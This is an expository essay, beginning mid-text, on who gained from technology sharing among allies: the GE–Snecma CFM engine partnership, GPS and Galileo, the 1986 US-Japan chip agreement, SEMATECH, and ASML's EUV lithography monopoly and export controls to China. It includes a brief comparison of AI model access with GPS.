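- GE would pay the US government $20,000 for each engine, to repay part of the cost of the bomber programme.
- France would not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft.

At first Snecma kept the cores at its plant in a locked room that even its own president could not enter. GE employees attached the French parts inside the room and then brought out the assembled engine. GE had little reason to object to these rules, since it did not expect to learn much from Snecma. American officials noted in 1976 that GE was "privately pleased" that the French were excluded from the core.

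Those officials were then considering a similar proposal from Pratt & Whitney, which wanted to build an engine with Rolls-Royce, the German firm MTU and Fiat of Italy. The British had some leverage. They argued that Rolls-Royce was Pratt & Whitney's equal, and reminded Washington that jet engine technology had always flowed from Britain to America. President Ford let Rolls-Royce, but not MTU or Fiat, work on the engine's core. As with nuclear weapons, the Americans shared most with the ally that needed their help least. Rolls-Royce left the project the following year.

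### What each side earned

GE and Snecma founded CFM International as an equally owned company in 1974. Its first order came in 1979, weeks before the partners were due to shelve the programme, according to GE Aerospace's *How legendary astronaut Neil Armstrong helped launch the CFM engine*. By 1985 the company's engine, the CFM56, had been chosen for the Boeing 737, the Airbus A320 and the US Air Force's tankers.

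FlightGlobal describes the division of work in a feature for the company's fiftieth anniversary. GE makes the core. Snecma, now called Safran Aircraft Engines, makes the fan, the low-pressure compressor and turbine, and the accessory gearbox. Each owns the rights to its own technology. They split the revenue equally but never share their costs, so that

a partner's profit = half of CFM's revenue − that partner's own costs

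Suppose an engine sells for $10 million, which GE and Safran split equally. If GE's half costs $4 million to make and Safran's costs $4.5 million, GE earns $1 million and Safran earns $500,000. If Safran then cuts its costs by $200,000, it keeps all of the savings. Neither partner can gain by exaggerating its costs or has to show the other its accounts.

The arrangement also means that CFM has no profit of its own to report, so one can compare the partners' revenue but not their profits. By 1999 the company had taken orders for more than 13,000 engines worth about $65 billion, according to CFM International's *CFM Marks 25th Anniversary, Delivers 10,000th Engine at 1999 Paris Air Show* (1999). Each partner's half would be about $32.5 billion, although airlines often get large discounts on new engines and the makers earn much of their money later from spare parts. Total orders have since reached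 54,000, including those for the LEAP, a successor engine.

The US Treasury did less well. The average order by 1999 was worth about $5 million, so a royalty of $20,000 was roughly 0.4 percent of the price. Officials had expected about $80 million in total, which implies sales of 4,000 engines, and GE had promised to pay the royalty for only some years. But the government had other reasons to approve the deal, including jobs and exports that might have gone to a European consortium, and it kept control over where the cores could go.

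Snecma probably gained the most relative to where it started. It had been a small company in the airliner market, and it became half-owner of the world's best-selling airliner engine without getting the core. France got the wages and taxes from its half of the work. GE got capital, a way into Europe and an equal share of a much larger business than it might have built alone. The fear that GE was training a competitor has not come true so far, since Safran still sells large airliner engines only through partnerships.

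### Why copying became harder

The Soviet Union copied the Nene in 18 months. China began work on its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s, but the engine became common in Chinese fighters only in the 2010s. In the meantime China bought engines from Russia.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2018), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that imitation no longer saves much time or money because weapons have become so complex. Many scholars had assumed that a latecomer has an advantage because it can use the leader's research without paying for it. Imperial Germany could build a battleship to match Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to match American fighters even with the help of cyber espionage.

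Part of their argument concerns the number of things that can go wrong. They point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with one engine. Suppose an engine has 1,000 parts that must all work, and each has a small, independent chance *q* of failing. Then

chance that the engine fails = 1 − (1 − *q*)^1000 ≈ 1000 × *q*

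For an engine's failure rate to stay below 0.1 percent, each part must fail less than once in a million times. A copied engine can therefore be much worse than the original even if every part is nearly as good.

The other part concerns tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but cannot fully write down. Gilli and Gilli's *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, quotes Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Turbine blades, for example, work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so manufacturers grow each one as a single crystal with cooling channels inside. A stolen drawing gives the shape of the blade but not the years of trial and error behind a furnace that produces good ones. Lithography machines, which print the patterns on computer chips, are hard to copy for similar reasons.

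American officials had drawn the same distinction in 1976. NASA was willing to let Pratt & Whitney exchange finished designs and hardware with Rolls-Royce, but not its design methods or manufacturing know-how. The Defense Department believed that the United States led by five to seven years in techniques such as controlling how metal solidifies. If the department was right, even Rolls-Royce, one of the world's three leading engine makers, could not easily work out these methods from the finished product.

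Robert Farley accepts the argument for the most advanced systems but doubts how far it extends. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he observes that many technologies that matter in war, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master. A missile's engine only has to work once. A country that cannot match the best fighter may be able to destroy it on the ground with cheaper weapons, which would make the leader's engines worth less than they seem.

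China's later progress also weakens the argument, though it does not refute it. By the end of 2025 most new Chinese fighters had Chinese engines, and China was moving its J-20 stealth fighter to a more powerful model, the WS-15. Outsiders can't judge how good these engines are, because China does not publish how often they fail or how long they last between overhauls. The difficulty of making jet engines delayed China by a few decades, which is a long time in business and in war, but did not stop it from eventually making its own.

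Progress is easier to judge in civil aviation, where an engine needs a safety certificate before airlines can use it. China was still testing its CJ-1000A engine in 2025. At the start of 2026, the country's new airliner, the C919, still used CFM engines for all passenger flights.

### The C919 suspension

The C919 competes with the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320 and uses a version of the LEAP engine. Washington granted an export licence for the engine in April 2020, Royce reported in *US Gives Green Light For LEAP Engine Export to China* (2020). In late May 2025, during a trade dispute, the Commerce Department suspended sales of the engine. The department was reviewing "exports of strategic significance to China", according to AIAA's *U.S. Pauses Sale of CFM Aircraft Engine to China* (2025). Flying reported in *U.S. Blocks Sale of CFM Aircraft Engine to China* that China accused the United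 States of abusing export controls.

The suspension lasted little more than a month. China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and other parts, so each country was withholding something the other could not quickly replace. The two governments reached a truce in June under which China would ease its limits, and in early July the Commerce Department told GE that it could resume deliveries.

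France had no part in the decision, although Safran assembles the C919's engines at Villaroche, near Paris, and receives half the revenue. The cores come from GE, so an American order can stop a sale from a French factory. Pompidou won Snecma an equal share of the income in 1973, but the United States kept the bargaining power. Each time Washington interrupts supply, it gives China another reason to finish its own engine, the CJ-1000A. Once airlines can fly the C919 with a Chinese engine, Washington will have much less to withhold.

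## GPS: one country's system, everyone's benefit

The Global Positioning System (GPS) uses more than 30 American satellites to let a receiver anywhere on Earth work out its position and the exact time. Washington could stop engine deliveries for a single Chinese airliner, but it cannot withhold the open GPS signal from individual users. American taxpayers pay for the system, and people in every country use it for free.

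### How it works

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts its location and the time at which the message left. The receiver records when the message arrives, and

distance to the satellite = speed of light × (arrival time − sending time)

A GPS receiver with a perfect clock could fix its position from its distances to three satellites. But the receiver's clock is cheap, and an error of a millionth of a second changes each measured distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore uses a fourth satellite, which gives it four equations for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, altitude and clock error.

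A GPS receiver sends nothing back to the satellites, so the operator does not know who its users are, and serving a billion of them costs no more than serving one. The open signal is therefore a purer public good than nuclear deterrence, which the United States can withhold from a country by declining to sign a defence treaty with it.

The US military also broadcasts encrypted signals for its own forces, federal agencies and selected allies. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) calls this the Precise Positioning Service and says users need authorised equipment to decrypt the signals. According to *GPS Accuracy*, a US government page, the civilian signal will eventually be as accurate as the military one, but the military signal will remain more secure and harder to jam. The United States supplies the decryption keys, so it can revoke an ally's access to the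 military signal.

### How civilians got the full signal

The Pentagon started GPS in 1973 by merging Navy and Air Force programmes. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. About two weeks later the White House (1983) announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it was working. Officials expected that to happen in 1988, but the system did not become fully operational until 1995.

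During the 1990s the military deliberately made the open signal less accurate, a practice called selective availability, so that American forces would benefit from GPS more than anyone else. In 1996 President Bill Clinton promised to end this by 2006, and he ended it on the night of 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) told civilians they could now find locations up to ten times more accurately. The official prediction, in *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, was an improvement from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that one receiver had a horizontal error of only 2.8 metres in the first few hours.

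Clinton acted early partly to discourage competitors. Lewis (2004) writes in *Galileo and GPS*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that officials feared a degraded signal would give other countries a reason to build their own systems. In 2007 the government made the change permanent by deciding to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature that degraded the signal, according to an archived copy of *Selective Availability*. The armed forces would instead develop ways to deny the signal in one region, according to the current version. The United States can therefore still deny GPS to an enemy on a battlefield, but everyone else nearby would lose it too.

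### What Americans gained

In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2019), O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues at RTI International, a research institute, estimated that GPS produced about $1.4 trillion of benefits for the US private sector between 1984 and 2017. They interviewed nearly 200 experts and surveyed professional surveyors and smartphone users. The US standards agency NIST paid for the study.

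The researchers counted only the benefits GPS provided beyond those of the next best technology. For most industries, they assumed that without GPS the United States would have spent more on Loran, an older network of radio transmitters on the ground. Where Loran would have been good enough, they put the benefit of GPS at roughly zero. They also estimated what American industries would lose if GPS failed for 30 days.

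| Industry | Benefit, 1984–2017 (billions of 2017 dollars) | Loss from a 30-day outage (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 686.0 | 9.8 |
| Vehicle fleet management | 325.2 | 4.1 |
| Smartphone and other location services | 215.7 | 2.9 |
| Surveying | 48.1 | 0.3 |
| Oil and gas | 45.9 | 1.5 |
| Electricity | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| Mining | 12.4 | 0.9 |
| Agriculture | 5.8 | 15.1 (in planting season) |
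| Shipping, fishing and boating | negligible | 10.4 |
| Finance | negligible | negligible |
| Total | 1,354.8 | 30.3, or 45.4 in planting season |

Telecommunications accounts for $686 billion, half of the total, because mobile networks use the GPS time signal to coordinate their masts. This is also the least certain figure. It is based on what consumers would pay for faster mobile internet. When the researchers instead used what phone companies would pay for radio spectrum, they got only $81 billion. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $750 billion, below the study's own range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion. Consumer surplus may explain much of the gap, since a company will not bid for gains it cannot collect from its customers.

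The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS, found it contradictory to call GPS transformative while assuming that Loran would have kept improving. Both claims can be true, but the estimate of GPS's benefits depends heavily on how good one thinks Loran would have become, and it would be higher if Loran had stagnated.

The outage figures show how users can come to depend on a technology they hardly needed at first. Mariners managed well enough with Loran and other instruments, so GPS gave them little extra benefit. They switched anyway because GPS was simple and free, and the government then turned Loran off. Losing GPS for a month would now cost them more than $10 billion. Farmers could lose more from a month's outage in spring than they had gained from GPS in two decades. These figures are for an outage in which foreign satellite systems fail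 too, so they overstate what a country would lose if only GPS failed.

The $1.4 trillion excludes the military value of GPS and every benefit abroad, such as those to a Kenyan taxi driver or a French farmer using the same signal. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so the worldwide benefit could be several times larger, but this is only a rough estimate.

### Who made money

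The US government has spent about $1.3 billion a year on GPS since 2010, including the military part. About 90 percent of the estimated benefits came after 2010, or roughly $150 billion a year. O'Connor and colleagues estimate that, after discounting, benefits between 2010 and 2017 were about 100 times costs. The government charges no fee for the signal, so it gets money back only through taxes on the businesses that use it.

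Receiver makers earned far less than their customers gained. Garmin, one of the largest, had revenue of about $3.1 billion in 2017 and a profit of about $0.7 billion, and some of that came from products in which GPS was a minor feature. GPS was worth an estimated $50 billion that year to American vehicle fleets alone. Anyone could build a receiver because the government published the details of the open signal, and competition kept prices down. Garmin is hard to assign to one nation, since it has its main offices in Kansas, its legal home in Switzerland and large factories in Taiwan.

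Surveyors were among the first to buy GPS receivers, and by 2017 they reported that GPS had cut their labour costs by about 45 percent. Most American surveying firms are very small, and it is unclear how much of the saving they kept and how much they passed on to clients. The US government, which owns the satellites, got none of it directly.

### Why Europe built Galileo

Europeans could already use GPS for free, yet in 2002 they committed billions of euros to their own system, Galileo. According to Lewis, their main reason was political. A report for the European Space Agency had concluded in 2000 that Europe should not depend on foreign satellites for strategic or commercial purposes, and President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without Galileo, Europe would become an "American vassal". Supporters pointed out that the US military could turn GPS off at will.

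Lewis put the chance of that happening to Europe at nil, and wrote that Americans therefore suspected a commercial motive or a wish to constrain US forces. His judgement was reasonable in 2004, but it looks less sound now that European leaders doubt American military protection.

The United States' more concrete objection was that Galileo's designers planned to use frequencies that overlapped with M-code, a new American military signal. In a war, US forces would want to jam the enemy's satellite navigation while keeping their own, but the overlap meant they could not jam Galileo without also jamming M-code. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to his counterparts in all 15 EU countries asking them to keep Galileo off those frequencies. The letter may have backfired, since many European defence ministries had little influence over a civilian project.

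Washington first argued that Galileo was unnecessary and then that it should become part of GPS. By 2003 it had accepted that it could not stop the Europeans, and the two sides made a trade. Europe would leave M-code clear, and the United States would adopt Europe's signal design for its own future civilian signal. The White House (2004) presented the result as a way to protect allied security and eventually double the number of satellites with a common civilian signal. The UK government's *Agreement on the Promotion, Provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2008) gives the terms:

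- The systems must not interfere with each other, except locally in areas of military operations.
- Neither side may restrict access to its open signal except for national security.
- Both will try to provide open signals without direct fees.
- Each side will give the other's manufacturers the information they need to build receivers.

Users everywhere gained from this, because a receiver that can use both systems has more satellites in view. But the two governments paid extra for independence. Lewis notes that a single jointly run network would have needed fewer satellites and might have worked better.

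The Europeans had also hoped to recover some of the cost by letting a private operator sell premium services. Lewis wondered in 2004 how a paid signal would compete with a free one. Negotiations with the would-be operators collapsed in 2007, partly over who would bear the risk of low revenue, and European taxpayers paid for the system instead.

### China, Japan and India

China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003, and Lewis warned that China would use the partnership to learn about navigation satellites. It is hard to establish how much China learned, but it completed its own global system, BeiDou, in 2020, so its armed forces no longer need anyone else's signal. Japan took a cheaper course and agreed with the United States in 1998 to cooperate on satellite navigation. Its planned satellites would improve GPS reception over Japan and the surrounding region, but would not provide a separate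 military service.

There is only thin evidence for the popular story that India built its own system, NavIC, because the United States denied it GPS access during the 1999 Kargil War with Pakistan. ThePrint's *India’s NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) reports the story as fact. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* traces the claim to a 2014 Times of India article, which said only that the United States had reportedly refused. Ajey Lele (2016), an analyst at an Indian defence institute, found no official confirmation in open sources and pointed out that development started only around 2010.

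The story is also technically vague. India could receive the open signal unless the United States jammed it in the region. Washington may have refused access to the encrypted service or to other satellite data, but no public document shows that it did. Even without such an incident, Indian planners had reason to worry about depending on a foreign military.

NavIC has so far given India less independence than it wanted. Its early satellites used Swiss atomic clocks, several of which failed, so India still depended on foreign technology. By July 2026 only three satellites were usable, one fewer than needed to calculate a position, according to The Week's *Is NavIC setback a concern for India’s national security and defence preparedness?* (2026). IANS's *Dr Jitendra Singh lauds ISRO operationalising NVS-03; NavIC regains position* (2026) reported that service resumed on 3 December after India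 added a satellite carrying an Indian-made clock as well as bought ones. Lele told ThePrint that Indian military equipment relied on GPS and Russia's GLONASS.

### How Britain lost Galileo's secure service

A country can also lose access to a system it helped to build. Britain played a major part in Galileo, which has an encrypted signal for governments called the Public Regulated Service. After Britain voted to leave the EU, Brussels said it would lose access to the signal because EU law limited the sharing of sensitive security information with non-members. A British minister accused the European Commission of using Galileo as a bargaining tool, and newspapers reported that Britain might demand £1 billion in compensation, according to *UK says shut out of EU's Galileo sat-nav contracts* (2018).

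Access was still possible for countries outside the EU. Euronews (2018) reported that the United States and Norway were seeking access to the same service. But Britain wanted to help develop the secure parts as well as use them, and the EU was unwilling to let a non-member help develop them. Full Fact's *Where does Brexit leave us with regards to the Galileo project?* (2018) explains that by December 2018 Britain had given up seeking access for military purposes. Britain considered building its own satellites, then announced in 2020 that it would look for "new and alternative ways" to provide navigation, according to eoPortal.

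Leaving the EU cost Britain some of Galileo's benefits but not others. British phones still use Galileo's open signal, and British firms can build products on it. The UK government's *UK involvement in the EU Space Programme* confirms that companies based in Britain cannot bid for new EU navigation contracts, although their subsidiaries in the EU can. The armed forces lost a service they had never used, which was still approaching initial operation in July 2026, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services*. Britain can also rely on the American military signal, so a member without such a powerful ally would have lost more.

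### How far AI resembles GPS

As with GPS, other people build on AI models and may gain far more than the owner does. Foreign governments have the same reason to want an alternative, and several middle powers are planning their own AI systems.

GPS costs about $1.3 billion a year however many people use it, whereas every answer from an AI model uses computing time and electricity. The companies that own the strongest models need revenue to pay for this. The US government could afford to give GPS away because it had already built the system for its armed forces.

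A company that runs a closed AI model knows which account sends each request, so it can also cut off a person, a firm or a whole country in minutes without affecting other customers. The United States would have to jam a whole region to deny GPS to one country, which would disrupt its neighbours and passing aircraft. A lead in closed AI models therefore gives much more bargaining power than GPS ever did, at least while the alternatives are worse. Most phones combine GPS with foreign systems of similar accuracy, so losing any one system would matter little to an ordinary user.

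Open-weight models are closer to GPS, since another download costs the developer almost nothing and the developer can't choose who uses the model. But users have to pay for the computers that run it. A downloaded model also keeps working without its developer, while a GPS receiver is useless once the signal stops.

What happened to the mariners could happen to users of closed models. A company might adopt a model to save a little money, then give up the staff and software that did the work before. If it later lost access to the model, it could lose far more than it had saved.

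## Semiconductors: from the US-Japan agreement to a Dutch monopoly

Governments run the satellite navigation systems, but private companies make and sell semiconductors, the chips that store and process data in computers. For most of the 1960s and early 1970s, American firms held more than two-thirds of the world chip market. By 1987 their share had fallen to about 37 percent, and Japanese firms held 47 percent (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, a report for Congress). Between 1986 and 1997 the US government backed a trade agreement with Japan, a research consortium, and a partnership between chip makers and national laboratories. It intended all three to help American firms, but foreign firms ended up with much of the money.

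### Price floors and the 20 percent aim

The dispute with Japan centred on DRAMs, the memory chips that hold data while a computer is working on it. One firm's DRAM was much like another's, so firms competed on price. According to Douglas Irwin's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996), the American share of this market fell from 70 to 20 percent between 1978 and 1986, while Japan's rose to about 75 percent. Computer sales slumped in 1985 and chip prices collapsed. Every American firm that sold DRAMs to other companies then left the business, except Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho.

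The American chip industry accused Japanese firms of dumping, which in trade law means selling abroad below cost or below the home price. It also argued that Japan's market was closed, citing American firms' 55 percent share of chip sales in Europe but only 11 percent in Japan. Irwin doubts both charges. Japanese firms were losing money and laying off workers too, and weak demand explained three-quarters of the fall in American revenue in 1985. As for the closed market, Japan's largest chip makers were also among its largest chip users, so they made many of the chips they used.

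The two governments settled shortly before midnight on 30 July 1986, just before heavy American duties were due to become final. They agreed on three things:

- The US Commerce Department would set a minimum price every quarter for each Japanese firm's exports to the United States, based on that firm's costs.
- Japan would monitor its firms' prices in other countries, so that they did not simply dump chips there.
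- In a secret letter, Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, and said it thought this could happen.

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no legal power to make firms charge more or buy American chips. It pressed them to produce less, and could delay the export licences of those that refused. Prices soon differed so much between countries that traders bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them across the American border. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 per chip made one trip worth around $50,000.

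President Reagan decided in March 1987 that Japan was not complying, and the following month he imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) breaks this down into $135 million for continued dumping in other countries and $165 million for slow progress towards the 20 percent. The United States lifted the dumping tariffs by November but kept the others until 1991. European buyers faced higher prices under a deal their governments had not signed. The European Community complained, and in 1988 a world trade panel ruled that Japan's monitoring of prices in other countries broke the rules.

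### The gains from higher prices

An agreement that makes exporters sell less at a higher price can leave them richer. With

exporter's profit = chips sold × (price − cost per chip)

suppose that Japanese firms make a chip for $2.00 and sell 100 million of them at $2.20. They earn $20 million. If they cut sales to 90 million and the price rises to $3.00, they earn $90 million. A tariff would also have raised the price for American buyers, but the US Treasury would have collected the difference.

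The figures here are invented, but something similar happened. The price of a common DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, partly because of the production cuts and partly because computer sales had recovered. Japanese firms reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 on the newest type of DRAM alone. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concludes that the price floor harmed American industrial interests more than Japanese ones. The floor guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers, about 90 percent of them Japanese. It did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their foreign rivals.

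Irwin cites a rough estimate by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that American chip makers gained $260 million, foreign chip makers gained $835 million and chip users lost $1.2 billion. If all those users were American, the United States had a net loss of about $940 million. It gained about 2,300 chip jobs but probably lost a similar number in computer manufacturing.

Samsung and two other South Korean firms gained because the agreement did not cover them, so they could sell as many chips as they could make at the higher price. South Korea's share of the DRAM market grew from 5 percent in 1987 to 40 percent in 2001, while Japan's fell from 75 to 20 percent, according to *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, an encyclopedia article. The agreement can explain only the start of this shift, since the price floors ended in 1991. Korean firms also kept building factories through later slumps.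 Micron filed a dumping complaint against them in 1992, and the Commerce Department at first proposed a duty of 87 percent on Samsung, but reduced it to 0.74 percent after examining the company's actual costs.

Among American firms, Texas Instruments and Micron did well. DRAMs may have provided as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profit in 1988, and Micron's sales rose sixfold in two years. But none of the firms that had left the market came back. Several tried to set up a joint DRAM manufacturer, U.S. Memories, which collapsed in January 1990 because large buyers such as Apple would not commit to buying its chips. By then IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other computer makers had formed their own lobby against the price floors, and the two governments dropped them in 1991.

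### The case for the agreement

Clyde Prestowitz, the Commerce Department official who had persuaded the US government to start its own dumping case, was a prominent defender of the agreement. In his view, American negotiators had always asked Japan for "access" without saying how much, so Japan could reply that they already had it, and nothing changed. He thought a number gave the negotiators a way to check how much access Japan had provided.

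Results in Japan support him. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese chip market rose from 8.5 percent just before the agreement to 20.2 percent at the end of 1992. Irwin, who opposes such targets, accepts that pressure from MITI and a greater effort by American firms to sell in Japan probably helped. He finds little evidence that Japanese buyers had simply moved to products that Americans made better. But the share only barely met the target, in a year when Japan's economy was weak, and soon slipped back.

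The price floors also had some merit. They applied to EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its data when the power is off, and American firms such as Intel still made these. EPROM prices did not jump as DRAM prices did, because Japanese firms had a much smaller share of the EPROM market. A price floor may therefore help domestic producers when enough of them remain to supply the market. In DRAMs, the American government acted after most American producers had left the market.

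Neither man was neutral. Prestowitz had helped create the dispute, and Irwin worked for the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which was sceptical of the industry's case. On balance, the market-share target probably helped American chip makers, while the price floors mostly enriched their competitors at the expense of American computer makers.

### SEMATECH

Fourteen leading American chip makers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, in 1987. Members included Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Motorola, and foreign companies could not join. The Defense Department contributed $100 million a year, which the members roughly matched. SEMATECH aimed to improve American chip manufacturing, and increasingly did so by helping the chip makers' equipment suppliers.

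Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of what such a consortium does. Firms may spend too little on research that also helps their rivals, and a consortium could commit them to spending more. Or it could let them share research instead of duplicating it, in which case they would spend less. Only the first explanation justifies a subsidy, since firms that save money by sharing have good reason to pay for the consortium themselves.

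By one estimate, based on a comparison with other American chip firms, SEMATECH reduced its members' own research spending by about 9 percent, or roughly $300 million a year. This suggests that most of the research the government paid for would have happened anyway, although members did not necessarily learn less, because sharing may have given them more for each dollar. The estimate is shaky, though. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review, describes the effect as small and only marginally statistically significant. The members were also mostly large, established firms, whose spending might have grown more slowly than that of younger companies even without SEMATECH.

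People who credit SEMATECH with reviving the industry can point to the gains that followed. By 1997 American chip makers had 46 percent of the world market and Japanese ones 36 percent. American equipment makers, which had fallen behind Japan's in 1990, had regained the lead. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* reports that Congress's audit office concluded as early as 1992 that such a consortium "can help improve a U.S. industry's technological position". Irwin's simpler explanation for the recovery is that American firms did well to move from memory chips to microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, where they faced much less Japanese competition.

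Timing alone cannot settle this argument, and lithography is a harder test of it. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, and the United States had made keeping an American supplier one of SEMATECH's main tasks. *Foreign Participation in US-Funded R&D* (Borrus, 1998) reports that the consortium helped an American company, Silicon Valley Group, buy a lithography business that might otherwise have been lost. But SEMATECH never made American firms serious challengers to Nikon and Canon of Japan, which had most of the world market in the late 1990s, when all American firms together had less than 10 percent.

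### Why ASML got in and Nikon did not

A lithography machine shines light through a pattern and focuses it onto a silicon wafer. How fine a line it can print depends mainly on the light:

smallest feature = *k* × wavelength / aperture

Here *k* depends on the process, and the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can collect. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. If *k* is 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print features of about 12 nanometres, even with an aperture of only 0.33. But air and glass absorb EUV light, so these machines need a vacuum inside and extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses.

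American national laboratories did much of the early work on EUV in the 1980s as part of a missile defence programme. When government money ran short, Intel, Motorola and AMD formed a company, EUV LLC, which agreed in March 1997 to pay three of the laboratories $250 million to continue the work. In return, the chip makers would get discounts and royalties on any machines that used the results.

None of these companies built lithography machines, so they needed a partner that did. They negotiated with Nikon, which already had about half of the market. Critics in Washington feared that Nikon would take research begun with public money to Japan and put its American competitors out of business. The chip makers could have relied on Silicon Valley Group, but they did not want to depend on a single supplier, even an American one.

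ASML, a Dutch company, was a more acceptable second choice. Its market share was only 10 percent by Schacht and McLoughlin's figures, or about 20 percent by Borrus's. Borrus argued that admitting ASML would weaken the two Japanese companies, and that the United States should prefer partners from open economies. A small European firm also seemed less threatening to officials who had spent a decade arguing with Japan about chips. The Energy Department approved ASML's participation in 1999, while Nikon stayed out.

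In return, ASML had to promise to set up research and manufacturing in the United States and to buy components from American suppliers, reportedly 55 percent of the components in machines it sold there. Any technology from the laboratories would also remain subject to American export controls.

The United States did not get the strong American lithography company that Borrus had hoped for. ASML bought Silicon Valley Group in 2001, including a factory in Connecticut that now makes parts of ASML's machines. But ASML still assembles its EUV machines at Veldhoven in the Netherlands.

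### How ASML became the only supplier

It took about two more decades to turn the research into a machine that could run day and night in a factory. The light source was especially hard to build. In it, a laser hits tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin every second, turning them into a gas hot enough to give off EUV light. Cymer, an American company in San Diego, developed the source but fell so far behind schedule that ASML bought it in 2013.

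The cost also discouraged competitors. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC together promised ASML about €1.4 billion for research and bought 23 percent of its shares. Nikon and Canon, which had been losing sales of older machines to ASML, gave up on EUV. The first commercial products with EUV-made chips came out in 2019, and ASML is still the only supplier of the machines, as VerWey (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*.

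ASML makes only about 15 percent of an EUV machine itself, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography"*. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German firms. ASML gets the profit because it is the only company that can make all these parts work together and keep them working. The basic research was valuable, but the laboratories and EUV LLC could not sell a machine. In Teece's terms, ASML had the specialised complementary assets, including the engineers who service the machines in customers' factories. ASML made a net profit of €5 billion on sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

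American chip makers got the machines they wanted, but so did chip makers everywhere else except China. Intel, the main backer of EUV LLC, did not use EUV for mass production until 2023, about four years after TSMC and Samsung. By then Intel had lost its lead in manufacturing. An American company that paid for the research therefore gained less from it than an Asian rival that adopted EUV sooner.

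The US government kept leverage over ASML in two ways. ASML still builds its light sources in San Diego, so Washington could stop their export, much as it stopped engines for the C919. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States can also control products made abroad with American technology, even if they contain no American parts. ASML would risk heavy penalties if it ignored those controls.

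### Controls on sales to China

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports together through CoCom, a committee that eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Its members agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and any member could block another's request for an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists itself.

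Allies with more trade to lose often wanted shorter lists of restricted exports. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules for China, and others followed. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian firm secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Congress responded by banning the Toshiba subsidiary's products from the United States for three years. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives no member a veto over another's exports, so Washington now has to persuade allies one at a time or threaten them.

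The United States tried persuasion first. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters later reported that American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but found that American parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine's value, the minimum their rules then required. They lobbied the Dutch instead, and showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report when he visited the White House in July 2019. The Netherlands did not renew the licence, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

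In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Applied Materials and Lam Research each warned that this could cost them as much as $2.5 billion a year, and they did not want Dutch and Japanese competitors to take their customers. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its controls that July, and in September the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines.

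ASML at first lost much less than one might expect, because Chinese factories rushed to buy the older machines they could still get. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to about 40 percent in 2024. DUV exports to China still brought in roughly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*. ASML expects China's share of sales to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, but demand for AI chips has more than made up for the decline.

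Those older DUV machines are now the main point of dispute. Chinese companies use them to expose the same wafer several times, which prints finer patterns than one exposure allows. This costs more and produces more faulty chips, but some American experts believe it could give China millions of advanced AI chips. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised the possibility that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML replied that it knew where all 340 of its machines were, and as of July it had seen no evidence for the claim.

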